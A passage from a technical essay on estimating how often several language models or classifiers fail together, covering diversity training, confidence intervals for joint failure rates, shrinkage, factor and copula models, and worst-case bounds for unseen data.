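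The majority vote of all fifteen models, described earlier, was nearly ten points more accurate than the average model but six points less accurate than Gemini. The paper concludes that better reliability has to come from better models or reliable sources, not consensus. That conclusion is broader than the test supports, because the test gave every model an equal vote and did not try smaller groups chosen for accuracy, low correlation or both.

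Researchers had doubts about selecting for diversity long before language models. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared their ten diversity measures with ensemble accuracy in four experiments, and the results made them question the measures' usefulness for building ensembles. Shipp and Kuncheva tried ten measures and ten ways of combining classifiers on two datasets. Only the joint failure rate and a measure of item difficulty were reasonably correlated with the accuracy of a majority vote. This did not surprise Shipp and Kuncheva, since both measures also reflect the classifiers' accuracy.

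### Training networks to disagree

Developers can also train a group of models together and reward them for disagreeing, rather than choose among finished models. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with different rewards or penalties for disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no clear effect on another 29%. Penalizing disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles about as good as before or better. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a three-network ensemble fell from 71.5% with neither a reward nor a penalty to 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% with a strong one.

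Abe and colleagues explain this by noting that most of the images on which disagreement increased were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. If every network is almost certain of the right category, disagreement can increase only if some network becomes less certain of it. Small networks are less often both right and confident, so added disagreement harms them less.

The formula for pairs shows that whether more disagreement helps a pair depends on how accurate its models are. Suppose a pair answers two-option questions and follows the right model on 80% of its disagreements. Training then changes one model's answer on 1% of the items both got right and 1% of the items both got wrong. Models A and B were both right on 855 of 1,000 items and both wrong on 55, so the pair loses about 1.7 right answers (8.55 × 0.2) and gains about 0.4 (0.55 × 0.8). Two models with 60% accuracy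 and the same phi of 0.5 are both right on 480 items and both wrong on 280, so that pair loses about 1.0 right answer and gains about 2.2.

Training models to disagree only on errors would avoid harming correct predictions, but it would require knowing in advance where the errors are. Disagreement does less harm to numerical predictions, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement could help ensembles of large networks when they predicted numbers.

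### Which of these results come from new data?

Most of these studies don't test their model combinations on a different dataset. The information-based method was developed and tested on random parts of the same question sets, and the Colombian vote used a single set. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did test their models on a different image collection, Pascal VOC, where combinations of differently trained models again did best. However, they trained a new final layer with labels from that collection. The result is evidence that the models had learned different things, but it doesn't show how an unchanged ensemble would do on data without labels.

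When Abe and colleagues tested their ensembles on a remake of CIFAR-10, rewarding disagreement again helped small networks and harmed large ones. They also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks and tested them on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with corrupted images, and on CINIC-10, another set of images in CIFAR-10's categories. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with four networks of the same architecture. But on both the original and the new data, the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, even though these networks made very similar predictions.

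For shifts like these, a developer would do better to pick strong models first and use diversity to choose among models of similar strength. This approach could fail on data where the models with the highest benchmark accuracy do worst, as happened in the experiments with misleading cues and wrong training labels.

None of these studies chose one group of models by their error correlation on a benchmark and another by accuracy, and then compared the two groups on new data. That would be the most direct test of whether choosing models with low correlation helps.

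### Training models to extrapolate differently

Ross and colleagues designed a training method for the case where models agree on familiar data and could differ elsewhere. It uses each network's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would change the output fastest. If two networks' gradients are at right angles, a small change that has the most effect on one network has almost none on the other. The method minimizes

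prediction loss of all networks + λ × sum over pairs of the average cos² of the angle between their gradients,

where λ sets how much the second part counts. For example, suppose smell and colour both predict whether a mushroom is poisonous in the training data. One network can then rely on smell and another on colour without either losing accuracy. If the colours are unusual on new data, only one of them will be misled.

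The table compares this method with the ordinary networks described earlier, using the same test on the outer half of each dataset (the half farthest from its centre). AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive item higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Dataset | Error correlation, ordinary | Error correlation, new method | AUC, ordinary | AUC, new method |
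|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The method greatly reduced the correlation on all five datasets but clearly improved performance on only two. So even a low correlation on the new data did not guarantee a better ensemble. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because Ross and colleagues chose λ using labelled items from the outer half. People who use models on new data often lack such labels, and ordinary networks have no λ to tune.

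When the researchers split the data at random instead, networks trained with the new method had an error correlation of 0.9 on both the mushroom and electricity datasets, close to that of ordinary networks. On the outer half, the correlations were 0.3 and 0.4. The two tests used different networks and values of λ, so they don't show the same networks behaving differently on different data. Still, a test on familiar data would have given little reason to expect this method to produce models whose errors differ so much on unfamiliar data.

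Two older methods that reward different predictions on the training data had mixed results on the outer half. Both raised the AUC on ionosphere from 0.87 to 0.90 but did worse than ordinary networks on sonar and SPECTF. On SPECTF, one method's AUC fell to 0.72.

### Disagreement on unlabelled new data

Developers sometimes have examples of the new data before anyone has labelled them. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) uses such examples to decide where models should differ. Many classifiers can fit the same training data, and the one that would also be right on the new data may be among them. The paper therefore looks for a set of classifiers spread widely over these possibilities. After training one model in the usual way, it trains another to minimize

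loss on the labelled training data + α × agreement with the existing model on the unlabelled new data,

where α sets the weight of the penalty for agreement.

Suppose the existing model classifies the birds in Waterbirds by their background, and half of the new photographs show a bird against a background unusual for its kind. A model that recognizes the birds themselves would fit the training photographs and disagree with the existing model on that half, so the penalty favours it over another model that relies on the background. But if α is too large, the new model may disagree on every new photograph and, because there are only two categories, be wrong whenever the existing model is right.

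Two models that always disagree on a two-category task are never both wrong, but every vote between them is a tie, so the answer has to be chosen another way. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make this choice in a separate stage. They train several models that fit the labelled data but differ on the new inputs, then select one using extra information, such as a small number of labels for the new data. If two models always disagree and one is right on 90% of the new items, five labelled items are enough to identify it 99% of the time.

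Lee and colleagues report better performance on image and text tasks, when the mix of familiar groups changed and when the data came from a new domain. This result is compatible with the harm that Abe and colleagues found in large networks. They note that in earlier work, methods for increasing diversity had produced significant gains only with small networks or additional sources of training data. Unlabelled examples of the new data are such a source.

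This procedure produces a single model better suited to the new data, not an ensemble whose members compensate for each other's errors. It starts from models that all fit the same labelled data and are trained to differ only on the new inputs, so a search for low benchmark correlation could easily miss them.

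## How uncertain is a correlation estimated from one benchmark?

Accurate models make few errors, so two of them will both miss very few items on a benchmark of ordinary size. Suppose two models each have 95% accuracy on a benchmark of 500 items. If their errors are independent, they fail together on 500 × 0.05², or 1.25 items on average. If phi is 0.3, they fail together on about 8.4. With 25 errors each, every additional joint failure raises the measured phi by 0.04. The estimate is therefore imprecise even if the new data come from the same distribution as the benchmark.

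If a developer counts eight joint failures, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the joint failure rate runs from 0.7% to 3.1%. At a true rate of 0.7%, eight or more joint failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 3.1%, eight or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Redundancy is just as uncertain. If model A missed 25 items and model B got 17 of those right, the measured redundancy is 68%, but the interval runs from about 46% to 85%. If B's accuracy is exactly 95%, this interval corresponds to a phi between 0.10 and 0.51.

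Other intervals are slightly narrower. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, misses the true value too often on small tests, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods using a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval did best on simulated right-or-wrong data. For eight joint failures in 500, the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 3.1%, so the choice hardly matters. It matters more when there are no joint failures, because the usual formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

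Zero is the count that Chen's audit left on MATH-500, where no question out of 330 defeated all 67 models. If the true all-wrong rate is β, the chance of this result is (1 − β)³³⁰. Setting that to 2.5% gives the upper limit,

β = 1 − 0.025^(1/330) = 1.1%.

The best model missed four of the 330 questions, and for each of those, at least one other model answered correctly. The pool's measured redundancy for that model is therefore 100%, but with only four items the interval extends down to 40%.

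All these intervals treat the items as independent draws. Questions built from one template are not independent, so two joint failures on them may provide little more evidence than one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked for this dependence by correlating pairs of items across models, after adjusting for the models' ability and the items' difficulty. The correlation exceeded the usual threshold of 0.20 for about 1% of item pairs on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.2% on GSM8K. Where questions do come in sets, each set should count as one unit.

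### Why better models make the problem worse

OpenAI reports that the leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The table shows how many joint failures two equally accurate models would produce on a test of that size.

| Accuracy of each model | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures if phi is 0.3 |
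|---|---|---|
| 23.3% | 430 | 469 |
| 80.3% | 28 | 63 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 12 |
| 99% | 0.07 | 2.2 |

If two models are each 99% accurate and their errors have a phi of 0.3, it would take about 2,600 items to produce eight joint failures. Some researchers leave out pairs with too few errors. Tieman and Markou required at least 30 questions on which one or both models erred, which excluded 141 of the 703 pairs on AIME, a mathematics competition from which they used 90 questions. The excluded pairs probably include many of the strongest models, which are the ones people would most want to combine.

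The most precise estimates of error correlation tend to come from weak models, which people have the least reason to rely on. For example, the nine judges that Kohli tested were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which puts the all-wrong rate between roughly 4% and 7%. Their effective number was 2.18, with an interval of only 2.07 to 2.31.

### Choosing the pair that looks best

A pool of 67 models contains 67 × 66 / 2, or 2,211 pairs. Suppose every model has 95% accuracy and every pair has a true phi of 0.3. On 500 items, a given pair has a 0.2% chance of at most one joint failure, so we would expect about four or five of the 2,211 pairs to have so few, and their measured phi would be close to zero. A developer who searched the pool for the least correlated pair would find one that looked independent, even though its true phi was 0.3, the same as every other pair's.

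Choosing the pair on a random half of the items and measuring it on the other half avoids this problem. In this example, the chosen pair would be expected to fail together on 4.2 of the remaining 250 items, like any other pair. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results can recover some of the lost precision, but if the two halves lead to different choices, the average describes the selection method rather than either pair.

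The result can also depend on how the data are split. In the June version of his study, Chen compared answers from three different models with three answers from the best single model. He used some of the sampled answers to estimate correlations and the rest to measure accuracy. Across 60 splits, the three models' advantage averaged 2.7 percentage points and ranged from 1.0 to 5.0. One favourable split had given 5.5.

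Choosing the best single model causes the same bias, since some of its lead may be luck. The project page for Chen's study, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*, accounts for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error among all 67 candidates. The correction replaces the best model's measured accuracy of 98.8% with a lower limit of 95.2%, so the most that a perfect router could add rises from 1.2 points to 4.8.

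Searching for unusually similar pairs can also mislead. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as an unusual fruit, and tested all 5,460 pairs for unexpected matches. At the usual 5% threshold, about 273 pairs would look related by chance, so the paper used a method that limits the share of false findings. One version of the test still flagged 515 pairs, but it flagged none after the paper also adjusted for how far each model tends to stray from common answers. Similarity within model families was still visible when the pairs were pooled. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model was from the same family, compared with 43 expected by chance. The questions have no right answers, so the result concerns shared choices rather than errors, but it illustrates how a pattern too weak to detect in single pairs can show up in groups.

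### Shrinking towards a common value

Several statistical methods give less variable estimates from the same answers, but none corrects for a change of distribution. For instance, the two models with the shared cue had a phi of 0.03 on the benchmark distribution and 0.72 on data where the cue failed half of the time, so even a perfect estimate of the benchmark phi would be far too low for the new data.

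Shrinkage reduces the noise in the differences between pairs. It moves every measured correlation r part of the way towards a common value t, usually the average:

shrunk correlation = (1 − w) × r + w × t.

Ledoit and Wolf, who developed the method for stock returns, choose the weight w to minimize the expected squared distance between the estimated matrix and the true one. If one ignores the noise in the average, their rule becomes

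w = sum of the sampling variances / sum of the squared distances (r − t)²,

with a maximum of 1. The more of the spread that noise could explain, the further the values move.

Suppose three models each have 95% accuracy on 500 items, and the measured correlations between their errors are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so the sampling variances add up to 3 × 0.09², or about 0.024. The squared distances from the average of 0.30 add up to 0.045. Dividing the first sum by the second gives w = 0.54, the weight on the average, and the shrunk correlations are 0.23, 0.30 and 0.37. With four times as many items and the same measured correlations, w would be 0.135 and the shrunk correlations would be 0.17, 0.30 and 0.43.

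The pairwise correlations between Kohli's judges would need hardly any shrinkage. Their standard deviation was 0.11, and each had a standard error of roughly 0.03, so w would be under 0.1.

Shrinkage assumes that the pairs are broadly comparable. If one pair consists of two versions of the same model, moving its correlation towards the average makes their errors look less correlated than they are, so pairs of models known to be related need a separate average to shrink towards. Shrinkage also does not reduce the uncertainty in the average.

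### Separating difficulty from residual dependence

A one-factor model assumes that a single hidden quantity, such as difficulty, links all the models. Each model has a loading l, which measures how strongly that quantity affects it, and

correlation between A and B = l_A × l_B + residual.

For 67 models, using one loading per model replaces 2,211 correlations with 67 loadings, so noise in any one pair has little influence. With three models, there are three correlations and three loadings, so the loadings can usually reproduce the correlations exactly, leaving no residual to examine. Four models have six correlations and four loadings, which leaves two degrees of freedom to test the assumption that one loading per model is enough.

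The factor needn't be difficulty. Hossain and colleagues analysed their AI judges' errors on 1,133 items and found that the main component, which explained 29% of the variance, had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of judges that erred on an item. They interpret this component as item difficulty. But a component on which all the judges load in the same direction is close to a count of errors, so a weakness common to every judge would give the same result. The second component, which explained 14.5%, is more informative because it separates judgments made by comparing two responses from those made by rating each on a scale.

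*AI Cartography* (2026) derives how a habit that the main factors leave out, such as misreading a certain format, would appear in the residuals. The habit adds b₁ × b₂ × σ² to the covariance between two items, where b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly it affects each item and σ² measures how much the models differ in it. If b₁ is 0.5, b₂ is 0.4 and σ² is 1, the extra covariance is 0.2. Reading the items with the largest residuals may reveal the habit. But if every model has the habit equally, σ² is zero and it doesn't appear in the residuals.

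Item-response models, like the one Zinner used, do the same job for right-or-wrong answers. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, correlated the residuals from a similar model,

probability that model j answers item i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θ and a are again ability and discrimination, and d is how easy the item is. The data came from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with each answer option treated as a separate item. When d was the same for every item, most correlations were strongly positive. When it could vary, they shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

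That might mean the models have little in common beyond facing the same questions. A second experiment makes this less certain. When Jo and colleagues fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, their correlations looked like noise and became visible only as other developers' models were added. If every model in the sample misses a question, the fit counts that question as hard, even if models outside the sample would find it easy. The same thing happened with 40 random forests trained to predict people's incomes.

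A simpler adjustment subtracts each item's average failure rate from every model's result. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also removes item difficulty in one of the measures it applies to 18 models. In a small pool, subtracting the average makes the models' results negatively correlated. If m equally accurate models make independent errors, their adjusted results have a correlation of −1 / (m − 1), which is −0.06 for 18 models and −0.5 for three. Estimating difficulty only from models outside the pair being compared avoids this.

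Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can account for any dependence, so using a more complicated one doesn't settle the matter. For example, it could sort the items into four types, one for each cell of the two-by-two table for A and B. Within each type, both results are certain, so no correlation remains, but the types only restate what happened. In the Hugging Face data, allowing a second kind of ability split the AI models into two clusters that matched their developers and origins better than the subjects they were good at. Adjusting for that ability would have removed the dependence the researchers were looking for. They recommend deciding in advance which causes of agreement to adjust for, and reporting results under several reasonable choices.

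### Hidden scores and rare joint failures

The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden scores in the normal model described earlier, where a model errs when its score falls below a threshold. It is the value r that satisfies

joint failure rate = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(e₁), Φ⁻¹(e₂); r),

where Φ₂ gives the probability that two normal variables with correlation r both fall below their thresholds. For two models with 95% accuracy and a phi of 0.3, r is 0.63. Unlike phi, it has no ceiling that depends on the gap between the models' accuracies.

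*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* uses a Gaussian copula, which extends this to a whole group of models by giving all their hidden scores a joint normal distribution. The copula can estimate the all-wrong rate from pairs of models, even if the benchmark contains no item that every model missed. This avoids relying on a very small, unstable count, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

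For rare joint failures, the assumption matters a great deal. Chen contrasts the copula with a model in which a small share of items defeats every model and errors on the rest are independent. Suppose ten models each have 95% accuracy and every pair has a phi of 0.3. Both models can reproduce these figures exactly:

| Assumption | All ten models wrong |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed hidden scores | 0.14% |
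| 1.55% of items defeat every model, other errors independent | 1.55% |

The second rate is eleven times the first, and pairwise correlations can't show which is right. The gap widens as the group grows, because the first rate falls towards zero while the second never drops below 1.55%. Counting the benchmark items that every model fails helps to distinguish the two only if there are enough items. On 500 items, ten such models would all fail on about 0.7 items under the first assumption and about 8 under the second.

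Using phi for the hidden-score correlation, which makes votes look too good, has a large effect here. With 0.3 in place of 0.63, the copula predicts that all ten models fail on 0.001% of items. Chen made this mistake in an early analysis of MATH-500. The average phi of 0.53 gave a predicted all-wrong rate of 0.16%, while the average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78 gave 2.1%. (Both came from the grading he later corrected, so neither describes the models.)

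The tetrachoric correlation is unstable when two models fail together on few items. Two independent models with 95% accuracy have no joint failure on 500 items 29% of the time, and the estimate is −1 unless the software adjusts the empty cell. Estimating each pair separately can also produce a matrix of correlations that can't all hold at once. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, for example, then B and C can't be uncorrelated. Chen's 67-by-67 matrix had 26 negative eigenvalues, meaning that some weighted sums of the hidden scores would have a negative variance. Replacing it with the nearest valid matrix lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74. Shrinking the matrix towards a valid one can also fix this.

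### Repeated answers

A language model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. This randomness lowers the correlation measured from single answers. If R is the share of the variance in a model's errors that stays the same from run to run, then

correlation from single answers = correlation of stable errors × √(R_A × R_B).

If two models have a phi of 0.3 on single answers and R is 0.6 for both, their stable errors have a correlation of 0.5. The phi of 0.3 is the right figure for a system that asks each model once. If a system averages many answers from each model, the correlation is closer to 0.5, because averaging removes the random part of the errors and leaves the stable part.

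*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated stable error from variation between repeated answers by asking models for the same rough numerical estimates several times. For the median model, the errors of two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.906, so most of the error was stable. Averaged over repeated answers, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.827. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. After the paper subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors of models answering together had correlations between −0.010 and 0.032, as expected if the models draw their answers independently.

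Repeated answers reduce the noise from a model's own randomness but do not add questions to the sample. Tieman and Markou's five answers per model give up to 25 pairings on each question. If one model is wrong on three of its runs and the other on two, both are wrong in six of the 25 pairings, which gives a better estimate of the chance that both get that question wrong than a single pair of answers would. The extra runs add nothing if each model gives the same answer every time.

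### Resampling whole models

Pairs that share a model are not independent observations. If one model has an odd set of errors, it affects every pair that contains it. Tieman and Markou write a pair's value as an overall mean plus an effect for each of its two models plus an effect of the pairing itself. With M models, the average over all pairs then has

variance = 4σₐ² / M + σₑ² / (number of pairs),

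where σₐ² is the variance of the model effects and σₑ² that of the pairing effects. Suppose the model effects account for 60% of the variation among the 703 pairs formed by 38 models. The average is then about as uncertain as one from 31 independent pairs, and its margin of error is almost five times as wide as a calculation with 703 independent pairs would suggest. More questions would not solve this, because the first term shrinks only as the number of models grows.

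To get an honest interval, Tieman and Markou resample whole models:

1. Draw 38 models at random from the original 38, allowing repeats.
2. Form all pairs of different models among those drawn. A model drawn twice brings all its pairs twice.
3. Recalculate the statistic from these pairs.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In 300 simulations with no true association, these intervals wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, against a permitted 5%.

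In his June study, Chen tested whether voting among three models helped more when their errors were less correlated, using all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. Treating the trios as independent gave an interval only about a third as wide as one that allowed for shared models. The wider interval, from −0.07 to 0.34 around a slope of 0.13, includes zero, so the data no longer showed a clear effect.

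Resampling models is appropriate for a claim about models in general, such as whether companies' models resemble one another. When the two models have already been chosen, the uncertainty comes from the questions, so the calculation should resample the questions.

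## How can redundancy be estimated for data not yet seen?

Two models' error rates limit how often they can fail together, on new data as on a benchmark. If the rates on the new data are e₁ and e₂, then

max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 1) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ min(e₁, e₂).

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If two models each err on 10% of cases, they may both err on anywhere from 0% to 10%, so the second model may be right on all, some or none of the cases the first gets wrong.

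The bounds can be just as uninformative for larger systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers chains of AI agents (language models that each carry out part of a task) in which every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 75% of the time, the chain might never succeed, because each step could fail on a different quarter of the tasks.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how the new data relate to data already measured. The methods below differ mainly in this assumption.

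### Planning for the worst group

A developer can divide the benchmark items by domain, format and difficulty, measure the joint failure rate in each group, and plan for the highest rate. This assumes that the new items will belong to the same groups and that the models will fail together as often within each group as before. If so, the joint failure rate on the new data is a weighted average of the group rates, so it cannot exceed the highest one, whatever the mix of groups.

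In the two-group example, the two models failed together on 0.04% of easy items and 14.4% of hard ones, so the developer would plan on 14.4%. If hard items will make up 40% to 70% of the new data, the range narrows to 5.8–10.1%.

Records of past use can supply such a range. If m of M recorded inputs belong to a group, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, suggest putting the group's expected share between m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s), where s is the weight given to prior opinion. With s = 2, three inputs out of ten give a range of 25% to 42%, and 30 out of 100 give 29% to 31%. The range reflects only differences in prior opinion, so sampling error adds further uncertainty.

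Tunctürk and colleagues' own test shows why the groups matter. Three language models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times each. No model failed on the two chemicals with a single statement. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. But a user can't sort new chemicals by their number of statements without first reading the statements correctly. The researchers note that a real system would need a feature visible in the input, such as molecule size.

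Error rates by group can lower the upper bound on how often two models fail together, even without any count of joint failures. Suppose half the questions are legal and half medical, and one model errs on 18% of the legal questions and 2% of the medical ones, while the other does the reverse. Each model errs on 10% overall, but they can't fail together on more than 2% of either kind, so the upper bound falls from 10% to 2%. In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini study a related problem for two separately written programs, where an assessor only partly knows how difficulty varies.

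When groups are small, the worst one looks worse than it is. If the true joint failure rate is 4% in each of 20 groups of 50 items, there is a 63% chance that at least one group has an observed rate of 10% or more. Shrinkage reduces this exaggeration, but the new data may also contain a group that nobody thought to measure, which is a more serious problem.

### Treating benchmarks as a sample

If a developer has several benchmarks, the variation between them is evidence of how far the next dataset might differ. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials and want to know what a treatment will do in a new setting. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a prediction interval for it:

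mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across studies, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. A confidence interval for the mean leaves out τ², so its width shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate. A prediction interval's width doesn't, because a new study will still differ from the average.

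Higgins and colleagues give an example with 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The interval for the average deficit was 0.19 to 0.53, clearly above zero. The interval for the true deficit in a new study was −0.01 to 0.74, which includes zero.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means there is no reason in advance to expect a higher or lower value for the next dataset than for the others. Higgins and colleagues treat this as a judgement of similarity, so the studies need not be a random sample. The judgement is poor if the benchmarks are exam questions and the new data are customers' emails, or if the developer already knows that the new data are harder.

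The formula also assumes that the true values are normally distributed, as *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains. Joint failure rates near zero don't fit this assumption because they can't fall below zero. Converting the rates to log-odds removes this limit. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* applies the same interval to a prediction model's performance in a new setting and examines which scales best suit the normality assumption.

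With few benchmarks, a single interval can be badly wrong. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of analyses in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. With five studies that differed a lot, intervals from one method, which relies on repeated simulation, covered close to the intended 95% of the true values on average. But about 60% of them covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%, so someone with one interval doesn't know how much it covers. For a case with seven studies, the formula above and most of its variants covered only 80% to 90% on average.

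### Giving every model the same fault

A stress test can measure what happens when models share a faulty input, which ordinary benchmarks rarely contain. Zinner's experiment with corrupted tasks is a good template because it separates the harm done by a fault from the harm done by sharing it. The steps are:

1. Prepare several faulty versions of each item, for example by putting different mistakes into the document that the models will read.
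2. Run every model on the clean item.
3. Run every model on the same faulty version.
4. Run each model on a version drawn separately from the same pool.
5. Compare the average failure rate and the joint failure rate across the three conditions.

Suppose two models each err on 10% of clean items and both fail on 3%. When the items contain faults, each model errs on 20%, and both fail on 7% if their faults are separate or 12% if they share the same fault. The faults account for the rise from 3% to 7%, and sharing them accounts for the further rise to 12%. If between 5% and 20% of inputs in use contain such a fault, and the models share it, both will fail on between 3.5% and 4.8% of inputs. This estimate assumes that the faults in use resemble the ones tested and that someone can put a range on how common they are.

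The pool of faults should be large. If it has only four versions, two separate draws match a quarter of the time, which makes the effect of sharing look smaller. In this example, the measured effect would be 5 points when the true effect is 6.7.

The estimate also depends on which failure is measured. Zinner found no clear effect of sharing on whether models noticed the corruption (dependence ratio 1.04, interval 0.95 to 1.14), although repairs failed together more often. A developer should therefore test the step that the system relies on.

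The same approach works for other things that models share. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and varied the second agent's model. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of those failures may have passed from the first agent to the second, but every condition included a handover. Using a different model as the second agent weakened the link between failures, but choosing one from another company made no clear further difference.

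They also found that phi can reverse the order of two conditions when the agents' failure rates differ. Because a stress test usually changes those rates, the joint and average failure rates are safer to compare than phi.

### Labelling items on which the models agree

A developer can track how often two models agree on new data before anyone labels it. If each item has one right answer, at least one model is wrong whenever the two disagree. Disagreement on 23% of items therefore means their average error rate is at least 11.5%. There is no corresponding upper limit, because both models can give the same wrong answer.

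Predicting accuracy from agreement requires a further assumption, such as agreement-on-the-line. Baek and colleagues suggest checking whether agreement follows a line on the new data before trusting the prediction. This check is useful but not sufficient. Yu and colleagues found rank correlations of about 0.8 between true accuracy and the agreement method's predictions on product reviews and online comments. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, none of the ten methods they tested had a correlation above 0.7.

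Labels are the remedy, and they have to include items on which the models agree. The calculation is

joint failure rate = share agreed × share of those wrong + share disagreed × share of those with both wrong.

A developer estimates the two shares of wrong answers by labelling a random sample from each set. On two-option questions the last term is zero, so all the joint failures are among the agreed items. Having a human review only the disagreements is a sensible way to correct errors, but it gives a poor count of them because it misses those on which the models agree. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues in which 57% of errors occurred while the models agreed. Those models were older kinds of classifiers used on network intrusions and hospital readmissions, so the figure may be quite different for language models.

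This method assumes only that the labels are right and that later data will resemble the sample. Later data may stop resembling the sample, which is a reason to repeat the labelling, particularly after the level of agreement changes.

### Choosing a group for the worst plausible correlation

A developer who has to choose models before seeing the new data can set a range for the error correlation within each group of models, work out how each group would perform at the worst value in its range, and choose the group that does best.

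Calculating that result requires a model of how errors coincide. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple one. With probability ρ, all members of a group are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. For three models with error rate e, the majority is then wrong at the rate

ρe + (1 − ρ)(3e² − 2e³).

Here are two invented groups of three models:

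| | Group S | Group T |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 12% |
| Measured correlation | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Range considered plausible | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Majority wrong at the measured value | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Majority wrong at the worst value | 8.6% | 7.2% |

Group S does better by about two points if the measured correlations hold on new data, but Group T does better by 1.4 points in the worst case, where S's correlation rises to 0.8. The choice depends on how seriously the developer takes that possibility.

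The ranges need a justification, or the outcome will be arbitrary. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several language models approve changes to computer infrastructure, has a reasonable default. It treats the models' correlation as potentially high if they share a family, a prompt template or a collection of documents, until data from the same domain justify a lower value. Group S might have the wider range because its members read from the same database and nobody has tested them on the new domain.

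The formula above also assumes a particular form of dependence between the models' errors. Suppose three models each err on 10% of items and every pair fails together on 4%. The formula gives a majority error rate of 5.2%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 4% (if every joint failure involves all three models) to 12% (if none does), so the vote could be less accurate than a single model.

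Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the share of each possible pattern of successes and failures as unknown, rather than assuming a shape for the distribution. They then search by computer for the worst combination of shares that fits the measured rates, allowing for sampling error. Each additional measurement rules out some combinations. On data from a four-step chain, increasing the number of measured quantities from ten to fourteen narrowed the range by 86% and raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%.

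They also prove that if the dependence model is wrongly chosen, collecting more data can make its interval less trustworthy. If the vote in the example is really wrong 12% of the time, a larger sample produces a narrower interval around 5.2%. Their own guarantee avoids this problem, but it still applies only to data like those measured.

### Assuming a minimum of common failures

Engineers who design safety equipment routinely allow for shared failures that they have never seen. Their usual tool is the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes to Fleming and describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. It splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts,

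λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ,

where the first part is independent failures and the second is failures from a common cause that disables every component in the group.

Tunctürk and colleagues adapt the model to AI. For two models with the same error rate e, the common part is c = βe, each model's remaining error rate is r = (e − c) / (1 − c), and

joint failure rate = c + (1 − c)r².

| β | Joint failure rate if each model errs on 10% | Joint failure rate if each model errs on 1% |
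|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.11% |
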